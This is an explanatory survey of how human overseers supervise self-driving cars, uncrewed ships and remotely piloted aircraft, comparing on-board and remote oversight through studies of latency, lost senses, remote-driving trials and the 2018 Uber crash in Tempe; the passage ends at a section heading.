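# Overseeing autonomous systems from on board or from afar, and the risks overseers bear

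## Who oversees an autonomous system, and from where?

Autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, uncrewed ships and pilotless aircraft, sense their surroundings and control their own movement for long stretches without a person at the controls. Nearly all of them still have human overseers, whose job is to notice and correct the machine's mistakes while it operates. Some overseers ride on board, where a failure can injure or kill them, while others work safely at a desk, sometimes on another continent. Captains and pilots have traditionally had what engineers call shared fate with their craft, meaning that if it goes down, they do too. It is hard to establish whether sharing the danger makes overseers more careful, because working on board differs from working at a desk in many other ways.

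### What the machine does and what the person needs

Much of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard for road vehicles from the engineering body SAE International. The standard centres on the driving task. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) lists the parts of this task as steering and speed control, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights and signals. Engineers build an automated system to carry out the task under stated conditions, such as certain streets or weather, which they call its operational design domain. A system at Level 4, on the standard's scale of 0 to 5, performs the whole task within its domain. If a part fails or the conditions no longer hold, the system must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, which is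 a stop or other fallback that leaves the vehicle in a stable state. Aurora's driverless trucks, for example, may pull off the freeway when no remote employee answers a request for help (Aurora, 2026).

Having the software call for a human only works if it detects the trouble. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) argues that many robotaxi incidents happened because the software did not detect that it needed human help. In such cases, only a person who is already watching can notice the problem.

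That person needs situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Anyone who was busy with something else needs time to build it. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for some thirty years, thinks ten seconds may be enough for a driver who is mentally ready and takes the wheel on an empty highway. In a chaotic scene it may take 45 seconds or a minute, and a remote driver, who sees and hears less, will find it harder still. These are estimates, not measurements, but if they are roughly right, an overseer whom the software summons will usually respond too late to prevent a crash that has already begun, whether they are in the vehicle or at a desk.

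### The posts, from nearest to farthest

A safety driver sits in the driver's seat of an automated test vehicle, watches the road much as an ordinary driver would, and takes over with the normal wheel and pedals when the car errs. The time to react depends on the traffic and is often a second or two. Engineers call a switch from automated to human control a disengagement, whether the person or the system starts it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles requires test companies to report each year the times safety drivers took control because of a technology failure or other concern.

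A safety monitor is an employee who rides along, often in the front passenger seat, with limited means to stop the vehicle. Hawkins reported in The Verge that Tesla's monitors had a kill switch for emergencies. A monitor sees nearly everything a safety driver sees, has about as little time to react, and would also be in the car during a crash. But a switch that only stops the car doesn't help when the car needs to swerve or speed up.

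Optionally crewed ships and aircraft, which can run with or without people aboard, have a similar role for an on-board supervisor, who watches the instruments and the view outside and can typically take manual control or shut the automation off. The time available to act varies far more than on the road. A supervisor may have many minutes when two ships are on converging courses, but only seconds when an aircraft is close to the ground.

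An overseer can also follow in a chase vehicle, an arrangement that Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, classes as remote. The controls may be a replica wheel and brake pedal, a touchscreen, or a single red button that shuts the system down. The overseer can see the machine and the traffic around it directly and may have to react as fast as a safety driver, but is not on board if the machine fails.

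A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates from elsewhere in real time, using the vehicle's cameras. One limit is latency, the delay before an event at the vehicle appears on the remote screen or before the vehicle responds to a remote command. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can already make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier work that a remote takeover within seconds at high speed would be unsafe, which leaves vehicles that have already stopped or are moving at less than about 10 mph. Tesla sets similar limits. It told Senator Markey in a letter that staff may take direct control only as a last resort and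 at 2 mph or less, and may then drive at no more than 10 mph.

A remote assistant answers the vehicle's requests or suggests a path, while the vehicle keeps control of its own motion. According to Waymo's letter, the car's software sends a request, and an available agent with the right certification looks at the scene, replies, and returns to a common pool. Replies take "a matter of seconds" on average. In the vast majority of cases, the software resolves the question before the agent answers, and it can reject the advice. All seven companies assured the senator that their software would refuse dangerous advice, but his office points to a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

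A remote monitor watches data from one or more machines without steering or advising them. Colley and colleagues rank this as the least intense form of remote work, in which information flows only to the person. How fast a monitor can act depends on the tools the employer provides, which might be a stop command or only a telephone. Companies differ on whether anyone holds this post. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. Zoox, another robotaxi firm, wrote to Markey that its remote staff monitor the fleet but get involved only when a request arrives.

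### Six roles and a joint terminology

Job titles leave out much of what a job involves, as the Waymo and Zoox descriptions suggest. Koopman therefore classifies people by what they must do, with an on-site and a remote version of each of six roles.

| Role | Duty | On-site example | Remote example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs at least one continuous control, such as steering | Ordinary driver | Remote driver |
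| Supervisor | Watches continuously and intervenes unasked | Safety driver | Person with a video feed and a stop button |
| Decision-maker | Answers a specific question or approves a plan on request | Occupant who confirms a lane change | Assistant who identifies the colour of a traffic light |
| Responder | Handles an incident that the automation cannot | Crew at a crash scene | Staff who plan a way out for a stuck car |
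| Standby | Stays ready to take up another role | Mobile response team | Pool of staff in a call centre |
| Maintainer | Fuels, cleans, repairs and diagnoses | Depot mechanic | Technician who checks a fault warning |

The distinction between supervisor and decision-maker matters most for oversight. A supervisor has to notice problems, while a decision-maker relies on the software to detect them and send a request. A company that employs only decision-makers has nobody whose job is to catch mistakes the software misses.

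*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), from a largely German group of research institutes and companies, proposes another way to settle the vocabulary. It divides driving software into three stages: Sense interprets sensor data, Plan chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and Act moves the steering, throttle and brakes. A remote person is assisting if the vehicle processes their input at the Sense or Plan stage, and driving if the input goes directly to the Act stage. The distinction doesn't depend on the equipment they use. For example, someone might turn a steering wheel to show that they would go around an object, but if the software uses this only as a hint that the object is real, they are assisting.

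Shi and colleagues do not treat remote monitoring as a separate category, because people monitor well only when they know what they are supposed to detect. They do require it when an assistant guides a vehicle outside its design domain, for instance by marking an area as drivable where the software had detected an object. The software may then ignore that object and fail to avoid a collision, so the assistant must keep watching and is, during that time, a supervisor in Koopman's sense.

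The schemes classify some cases differently. Koopman reports one from San Francisco, in which a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green and the car entered the intersection. Under the Sense-Plan-Act test, this was assistance. Koopman would probably count any remote help that involves vehicle motion as driving, whatever legal duties follow from the word. J3016 does not settle which classification is right. Bogdoll and colleagues noted in 2021 that classifying objects is a common example of remote assistance but also part of the driving task, which the automated system is supposed to perform by itself. Shi and colleagues' test is clearer for an engineer designing the link between the car and the remote workstation, but Koopman's roles are more useful for working out who catches mistakes, because they depend on who has the duty to notice them.

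### Five things that change with location

Moving an overseer off board changes five things at once.

1. The senses available. A remote overseer works from camera images and vehicle data. Koopman lists what goes missing: the direction of sounds, the feel of bumps and shaking, and good vision at night.
2. The means and speed of acting. A brake pedal underfoot becomes a command over a network, or a suggestion that software may refuse. At Motional, a robotaxi company owned mostly by Hyundai, information takes about 300 milliseconds to reach the remote agent and 80 to travel back, according to Markey's office.
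3. The overseer's own physical danger. At a desk the risk of being in the crash is gone. On board it is real but smaller than the risk to people outside: the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 left its safety driver unhurt.
4. The number of machines per person. A safety driver has one car. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or more than 40 cars each. China long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three cars and has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, a secondary account.
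5. Closeness to the people who could be harmed. Someone in the car hears the passengers and sees a pedestrian through the windscreen. Motional's agents get outside cameras only, with no picture or sound from the cabin, while Tesla's can talk with riders.

The number of machines can affect performance even when nothing else on the list changes. Colley and colleagues had 23 people guide simulated cars through road works from a single screen, with one to four requests arriving together and 120 seconds to resolve them all. They could handle several requests at once, but did worse as the number grew. Everyone sat at the same desk and nobody was in danger. The simulation left out latency, so the task would probably be harder in a real control room.

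If on-board overseers caught more mistakes than remote ones, fear of injury might be the reason, but they might also have heard a horn or had only one car to think about. Equal performance would be just as ambiguous, because good displays could make up for remote overseers taking less care. Companies also change the job along with the location. Waymo's remote assistants, unlike safety drivers, are not asked to watch the road continuously, so any comparison between the two groups mixes the effect of location with the effect of different duties.

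A cleaner test would change only where the person sits and keep the job, screens, controls and number of vehicles the same. Shi and colleagues point out that the J3016 standard allows a remote driver to be inside the vehicle, provided that person is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls. Researchers could therefore compare someone at a screen in the back seat with someone at an identical screen in an office. Even this would not completely isolate the effect of danger, because the person in the back seat would also feel the car move and be near its passengers. A chase vehicle offers a rougher comparison, since it removes much of the danger but keeps a direct view of the road.

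### How robotaxi firms moved their overseers

Electrek notes that Waymo began with safety drivers and gradually removed them as it gained confidence, years before Tesla did. According to CBT News, Waymo had logged more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven regulatory approvals before California let it charge for driverless rides. Its remote assistants work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines.

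Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, according to Insurance Journal's *No Mention of Robotaxi as Tesla Launches Ride-Hailing in San Francisco* (2025). In early 2026 it began adding a few cars without monitors. By August, a volunteer project had logged 170 Austin rides in 54 different cars over two weeks and found no monitor in any of them, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. This finding calls for some caution, because the data come mostly from riders who log their own trips and the project's creator had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, was also cautious. Tesla's own figure for miles driven without a monitor rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million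 by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

Remote staff may be involved even when a car's front seat is empty. Tesla has remote staff in Austin and Palo Alto but does not disclose how many cars each of them covers. None of the seven companies that Senator Ed Markey's office asked would say how often remote staff step in.

Other firms have moved their overseers directly from the driver's seat to a remote centre. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro, which makes the driving software for a robotaxi it is developing with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, tested for about a year with a safety driver. Driverless tests on Bay Area roads followed in late November 2026, as *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026) also reports. *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las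 Vegas* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that Motional's cars joined the Uber app in Las Vegas in March with a human behind the wheel and have run without one since 2 December. Zoox already offered driverless rides there.

Companies keep overseers on board while they are still testing or lack a permit to operate without them. Only six companies may test without a driver on California's roads. Tesla was not permitted to run a driverless service there, and in early 2026 its Bay Area cars still had a person in the driver's seat, using driver-assistance software that requires the driver's constant attention. In Texas, Tesla has begun giving its own employees rides in the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, so they share the car's physical risk but cannot drive it.

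## What can an overseer on board perceive and do that a remote one cannot?

A remote overseer works through cameras, radio links and screens. Most research on this equipment covers people who use it to steer vehicles or fly aircraft, not people who only supervise software. The findings partly apply to supervisors, who must notice the same hazards through the same equipment but must also realise that the software has missed them.

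### What goes missing, sense by sense

Pilots on the ground cannot feel the aircraft move, so they lose one way of noticing faults. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, draws on focus groups in which remote pilots recalled hazardous events and errors. One pilot expected an aircraft to level off at a set altitude, but its throttle had stuck and it kept climbing. The pilot could not tell until it was 300 feet too high, because the only evidence was a digital reading that arrived late. The pilot explained that in a cockpit you can feel the aircraft level off. Hobbs also mentions a remote pilot who, shortly before a crash, apparently did not know that the aircraft was upside down.

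Remote car drivers lose a less dramatic version of the same cue. For *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 professional remote drivers and interviewed four. The interviewees found speed hard to judge without feeling the vehicle accelerate and brake. Operators of heavy goods vehicles wanted an alert for when the vehicle starts to roll, which is hard to see on a camera image. Feeling the vehicle lurch might also remind an overseer on board that a crash would hurt, which is a separate benefit from noticing a fault sooner.

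Someone on board can feel from vibration that the air has become rough or the road has turned to gravel, and can hear hail on the fuselage or a change in engine speed. Sound is the easiest cue to restore for a remote overseer because it takes only a microphone and headphones. Three of the four drivers whom Hardin and colleagues interviewed found audio useful. Smell is harder to restore. A pilot on board may smell a fire, but a remote pilot will learn of it only if a sensor detects it or a gauge changes.

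An overseer watching a flat screen perceives depth less well than one on board. Remote drivers told Hardin and colleagues that they strained their eyes trying to make out small objects, and that wide-angle lenses distort the scene. Most felt comfortable after six to eight weeks, but one thought the brain took up to six months to adjust fully. Remote overseers also have less peripheral vision. Hobbs compares the view from some aircraft cameras to looking through a soda straw. T-junctions are difficult for remote drivers because they can't move a fixed camera to see past an obstruction, as a driver in the car can by leaning forward.

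Researchers had asked these people about difficulties, so their recollections show how a missing cue can lead to a mistake but not how often it does. Some of the trouble came from poor design rather than distance. One of Hobbs's pilots sometimes wrote down pitch and roll figures by hand because the display showed only the numbers and not their trend. On NASA's Ikhana aircraft, a routine signal to air traffic control took seven steps through on-screen menus, compared with one in an ordinary cockpit. Designers could fix both problems without putting the pilot back on board.

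### Delay, from the camera to the brakes

Latency builds up in stages. A computer in the vehicle compresses each camera image, a network carries it, and another computer unpacks it and puts it on the screen. Once the driver reacts, the command has to travel back, and the vehicle keeps moving all the while. Compared with someone on board who reacts equally fast, a remote driver therefore loses this much road:

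extra distance = speed × (delay to the screen + delay to the vehicle)

At 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, a car travels 3.1 metres during a total delay of 200 milliseconds. Braking slightly late has a large effect on the speed of an impact. Suppose an on-board driver and a remote driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. At the point where the on-board driver's car comes to rest, the remotely driven car still needs 3.1 metres to stop, so it is moving at √(2 × 7 × 3.1), or about 6.6 metres per second (roughly 15 mph).

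Delays are longer for aircraft. According to Hobbs, a command takes around 100 milliseconds to reach an aircraft from a nearby ground antenna, and the picture takes about as long to come back. Most of this delay comes from signal processing at either end, since radio waves cover the distance almost instantly. By satellite, the round trip can take 1,000 milliseconds or more. A hobbyist flying a model aircraft by eye, or an overseer in a chase vehicle, has only the outgoing delay. A pilot could hardly keep an unstable aircraft level by hand over a satellite link, so nearly all remotely piloted aircraft have some automation on board, which the pilot mostly supervises.

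Delay also disrupts radio conversation. In busy airspace, pilots wait for a gap on the shared channel before they speak. One remote pilot told Hobbs and colleagues that by the time a transmission had gone through the satellite, the gap had often closed and the message interrupted someone else's.

How much delay a remote driver can tolerate depends on the manoeuvre. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Neumeier and colleagues in which a delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving. At 300 milliseconds, people drove clearly worse in difficult tasks such as weaving between pylons, but often coped when the task was simple or slow.

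Trautmannsheimer and colleagues then tested longer delays on 25 people in a driving simulator. Their equipment already had a delay of 413 milliseconds, and they raised the total to roughly 500 or 700. With the longer delay, people reversed the steering wheel more often. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the plausible range runs from 0.7 to 7.6 times, which includes no effect. At the longest delay, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition when the picture was moderately compressed, but the researchers could not establish this when it was heavily compressed.

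People do not always recognise delay. In *Operating in the Unknown*, researchers ran three simulator experiments with 114 participants and a fourth in which 18 people drove a real vehicle remotely, with up to 340 milliseconds of added delay. They told only 26 of the simulator drivers about the delay. The others adapted their driving just as much, but put the difference down to their own alertness, the state of the controls or practice. An overseer who makes the same mistake will not report a deteriorating link.

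Everyone in these experiments sat at the same kind of controls while the researchers varied the delay or the picture. The results therefore concern what an overseer can see and how quickly they can act, not personal danger or the number of machines.

### When the link drops altogether

A radio link can fail for a few milliseconds or for hours. According to Hobbs, an aircraft that loses its link typically carries on with the last command it received while an on-board timer runs, so that it does not react to every brief gap. If the link is still down after a preset interval, the aircraft starts a programmed procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a fixed point. When the link returns, the pilot has to check that nothing entered during the gap will cause a sudden change, and decide whether the original plan still makes sense.

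Because the link can fail, remote pilots must plan for the possibility that any command might be the last to get through, which pilots on board need not consider. If the link fails during a short turn towards rising ground, for instance, the pilot cannot turn the aircraft back. The procedure programmed for a lost link also goes out of date as the aircraft moves, and pilots may have to revise it as often as every ten minutes. On one flight nobody revised it, and the old procedure would have sent the aircraft into terrain if the link had failed. The link held, and the crew found the mistake when they handed over to the next crew. Another pilot's aircraft kept turning for home after brief interruptions, so the pilot set the timer that triggers the procedure to just under the length of the whole mission. This prevented the detours but effectively switched off the safeguard.

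Remote crews can also break the link themselves. They may fly the aircraft behind a hill, choose the wrong frequency, knock out a cable or trigger a screen lock. Hobbs points out that a pilot in a conventional aircraft cannot accidentally disconnect the cockpit from the rest of the plane. A remote pilot's radio calls usually pass through the aircraft as well, so losing the link also cuts off contact with air traffic control. One crew that lost its link needed several minutes to find the controllers' telephone number.

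A car in traffic that loses its remote link cannot keep going for minutes while a timer runs, as an aircraft can. One driver whom Hardin and colleagues interviewed felt "completely disempowered" during a network failure, even though the vehicle could perform an emergency manoeuvre on its own. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where such a fallback can fail. A driverless car reaches a construction site outside its design domain and calls a remote person to guide it through. If the link fails halfway, the person loses control, and the software may be unable to stop the car safely there.

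Several members of the same team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car braking in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind it, and judged the manoeuvre unsafe. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote operation only where a separate system in the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the remote link. An attentive safety driver can already do this by looking in the mirror, steering to the side and braking.

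### The same people in the car and at a desk

Two experiments compared people driving a real car from inside with the same people driving it remotely. In *Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving* (Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues, 2024), five drivers wove between cones 15 metres apart and kept the front left tyre on a line of tape, at no more than 18 km/h. The car and the remote station had the same make of steering wheel and pedals, and the video reached the remote driver's screen about 120 milliseconds late.

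At the desk, the drivers strayed farther from the line and corrected their steering more often. In the slalom they turned the wheel farther, adjusted the throttle less often and tended to drive more slowly. They took only slightly longer on average, finishing the slalom in 19.7 seconds instead of 19.2 and the line-following course in 22.1 instead of 21.3. Everyone drove from inside the car first, so practice should have made the remote driving better, but it was worse. However, only five people took part. Each drove each course three times from each place, but 15 runs by five people are weaker evidence than runs by 15 people.

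Zhao and colleagues also varied what the drivers felt through the steering wheel. One setting passed on vibrations from the road. Drivers at the desk rated it as much more realistic than the alternatives, but it made no significant difference to how well they steered. Drivers also perceived the same steering force as stronger at the desk than in the car, perhaps because they felt no other motion there.

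In *A Motion for No Motion*, Schippers, Schrank and colleagues (2025), from Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), had 20 drivers each drive a Toyota Prius around a closed track of about 50 by 20 metres. Each drove from the driver's seat, from a fixed remote station, and from a remote station on a platform that reproduced the car's movements, in varying order. The round-trip delay was 100 to 400 milliseconds. The drivers had to follow a lane, pass an obstacle, stop at a line and cross some bumps.

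The drivers kept to the lane equally well in all three conditions. When driving remotely, they left more room than necessary around the obstacle and stopped farther short of the line. They rated their situational awareness more than 30% higher in the car, and their workload scores were about 70 to 80% higher at the remote stations. The paper's results section says people drove faster remotely, but its discussion says they drove slower. The speed comparison would be doubtful anyway, because the researchers physically capped the car at 11 km/h only when it was driven remotely and just asked people in the driver's seat to keep to the limit.

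Leaving more room and stopping early are inaccurate but not dangerous in themselves. Schippers and colleagues suggest that drivers may have misjudged distances on the screen, or taken more care because they felt less in control. If the second explanation is right, some remote drivers compensate for what they cannot perceive by leaving a larger margin. That works when a driver approaches a parked obstacle at walking pace, but not when a child runs into the road.

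The moving platform helped people sense the road surface but did not improve any measure of their driving. DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), a public notice about the experiment, suggests that a simpler station may therefore be enough for car parks, logistics centres and industrial sites. Feeling the vehicle move may still be useful. At 11 km/h the car produced only weak forces, the platform could not reproduce long turns, and some participants noticed that its movements did not match the picture.

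Neither experiment provides much evidence about personal danger, because a person in a slow car on a closed track had little to fear. Everyone also had only one car to drive. On-board and remote driving differed mainly in the senses available and the speed of the controls, and remote driving was worse in both experiments.

### Who corrected whom in Las Vegas

The largest of these studies on public roads comes from Vay, a Berlin company that runs a car-sharing service with remotely driven cars. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analysed Vay's training drives in Las Vegas. Hans works in Vay's safety department. Between August 2023 and December 2024, 25 trainees drove 14,292 km on roads with limits of up to 35 mph, in daylight and dry weather. They had three screens, a normal steering wheel and pedals, and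 sound from microphones outside the car. A safety driver sat in the car and could override them by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel.

Hans and Adamy counted 183 times when the safety driver was right to intervene because the trainee had failed to react or had reacted badly. That is one justified intervention per 78 km, or every three and a half hours of driving. The count excludes technical failures and the mistakes of other road users.

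The trainees braked late for signs, failed to stop in time when a light turned red, reacted too late to other road users or obstacles, and drifted out of the lane. Late braking for signs and late reactions to others were especially common among beginners. Hans and Adamy also rated what would probably have happened without the safety driver. In 104 cases, they judged that other road users would have had to react, but without an emergency manoeuvre, or that the car would have committed a minor offence such as missing a stop sign. They rated 22 cases as likely to force someone into an emergency manoeuvre or to end in a severe violation such as running a red light. Only two carried a significant chance of damage to the car, and neither was likely to cause serious injury.

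Safety drivers intervened much less often as trainee remote drivers covered their first 400 km, and the improvement levelled off at around 400 to 500 km. In a separate questionnaire, 11 of 19 remote drivers described braking as a challenge, mainly because they could not feel the car slow down and had trouble judging distance and speed. Some learned to compensate by lifting off the accelerator earlier than seemed necessary, and one by lining up a box on the screen with the stop line. People therefore seem able to learn to manage a good part of the difficulty. However, safety drivers may have waited longer to step in as they came to trust a trainee, which would make the learning curve look steeper than it was.

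The study shows that a person in the car caught mistakes that a person with a good remote view had made. It does not measure how much worse remote driving is than driving on board, because all the interventions happened within a trainee's first 800 km and no matched group learned the same streets from the driver's seat. Novices in an ordinary car, with an instructor beside them, would also sometimes brake late. Unlike the trainee, the safety driver had a direct view, brakes that worked without delay, a body that could get hurt, and nothing to do but watch, so the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. A second person watching the same video feed might also have caught some of the 183. Vay could find out by asking observers, some in the car and some at a screen, to press a button when they would have intervened.

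### What a desk can offer in return

Remote overseers sometimes have a better view than those on board. Remote drivers told Hardin and colleagues that they sometimes see around the vehicle with less head movement than in a car. Hobbs thinks that a remote pilot with a well-designed traffic display will almost certainly know more about nearby aircraft than a pilot who has only the window. One remote pilot noticed another aircraft on a converging course and asked air traffic control about it, but the controllers had no information. The remote pilot then found the aircraft by turning the on-board camera and moved out of the way of the other pilot, who had noticed nothing.

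Cars can carry sensors that show more than a windscreen does. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) tested this with 18 people who steered a car-sized vehicle around a course of cones in a car park. Each drove once with ordinary camera images, once with a view generated by lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), and once with a front camera image next to a lidar view from above. Participants rated the combined display easiest to use, at 78 out of 100, compared with 65 for the cameras and 51 for lidar alone.

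Their driving improved less than their opinion of the display. They finished in 144 seconds on average with the combined view, compared with 149 with the cameras and 168 with lidar alone. Only the difference from lidar alone was statistically significant, although the abstract suggests otherwise. They hit about 1.6 obstacles per lap with the combined view and 1.5 with the cameras, which is no real difference. They stopped closer to the finish line, at 27 centimetres instead of 45, which fits the idea that a view from above restores some of the lost sense of distance, but Kuczma and colleagues do not report this difference as significant. Nobody drove from inside the vehicle, so the experiment does not show whether the combined view let remote drivers perform as well as a driver on board.

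Designers can also relay some of the missing sound and movement to a remote overseer. In a separate experiment, Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues found that sound and vibration improved drivers' sense of speed, while simulated motion helped them sense the road surface. As in the Delft experiment, the motion did not significantly improve driving. A desk that stays still spares the overseer real jolts and turbulence, but working at one is not always comfortable. Some of the drivers surveyed by Hardin and colleagues listed motion sickness as a source of stress.

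Most of these aids could also be used on board. A safety driver could have a lidar view on the dashboard, and airliners already carry traffic displays. Someone on board can in principle use a window as well as a screen, which a remote overseer cannot. But a vehicle with one seat for an overseer has no room for colleagues who could take over or help. Remote drivers can hand a car to someone else when they need a break, without having to park, and Hobbs reports that staff sometimes gather around a control station when something goes wrong in flight.

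Nobody seems to have established whether the extra people help. One pilot complained to Hobbs and colleagues that when more people are involved, several of them feel responsible for the aircraft, whereas in a cockpit it is clear who is in command. Handing over control also creates new ways to make mistakes. One person interviewed by Hardin and colleagues could not imagine wanting to swap drivers while the car was moving, because a new driver needs time to get oriented. Hobbs describes an aircraft that was parked with its engine idling and its parking brake on when control passed to another station. The controls there were set to 80% power with the brake off, and the aircraft jumped its chocks.

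## How well do overseers inside the vehicle catch its mistakes?

An overseer on board sees the road directly and has brakes that work without delay. These prevent a crash only if the overseer is watching and realises in time that the vehicle won't act. Safety drivers have probably prevented many collisions, but one of the best-documented failures of human oversight happened with a safety driver at the wheel.

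### The 2018 crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

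| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
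| 1.2 | Registers a bicycle fully in the car's path, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel to the left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks, although its safety drivers routinely encountered such pedestrians.

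Uber deliberately had the software wait one second before any hard braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard. Uber expected the safety driver to take over in that time but gave no signal that the pause had begun. After the pause, the car would brake firmly only if it could still avoid the crash by decelerating at no more than 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

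The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking might have saved the pedestrian. Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because its radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems working and ideal sensors. The simulated SUV missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, also tested a standard model on a closed course and found that it either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

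Without those systems, the pedestrian's safety depended heavily on the safety driver. The SUV came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian in view under the streetlights. If the driver had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds, the SUV would have stopped before reaching the pedestrian. But the driver was looking down towards a phone that streamed a television show throughout the trip.

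The NTSB found from cabin video that the safety driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the stretch of road where it later happened. In the last three minutes, the driver looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

The safety driver, whom prosecutors later charged, could have been badly hurt if the car had hit a lorry or a concrete pillar, but that danger was not enough to keep her eyes on the road. She was unhurt in the actual crash, which killed someone outside the car. An overseer's own risk gives pedestrians weak protection because a collision that kills them may leave a belted person in an SUV unhurt. A single case cannot show how much personal danger affects overseers' attention in general, but it does show that overseers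 on board can still fail to pay attention.

### One safety driver and hardly any checks

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the software while distracted by the phone. It said Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising safety drivers ineffectively and doing too little to counter automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department.

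Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it has usually worked. Researchers have found it in air traffic control and in simulated industrial plants. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so improving the software can make its overseer worse at catching the mistakes that remain. The Tempe safety driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB had already cited inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

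The agency called the safety driver's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. That is plausible, but streaming a show through an entire shift on the road also deliberately broke the rules. The safety driver may have trusted the car, been bored, or expected not to get caught. These explanations call for different remedies, and the evidence from the crash does not show which one applies.

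Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB thought that a second person might have noticed the hazard and would have reminded the safety driver of the job. However, nobody measured how many mistakes the second person had caught, and recording events on a laptop took some of that person's attention off the road. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and made watching the road an explicit part of that person's job.

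Uber had also installed a camera facing the safety driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 people who had broken its phone rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Since spot checks usually followed a report of a possible violation, the figure is a poor measure of how common phone use was. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe safety driver, who had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

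After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that chimes when the safety driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It would presumably have chimed many times on the evening of the crash. It would not have fixed the software's faults, but an attentive driver could have compensated for them. Gaze monitoring, a second observer and regular video checks could also be used with remote overseers, so their benefits do not depend on anyone riding in the car.

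### Counting the crashes that did not happen

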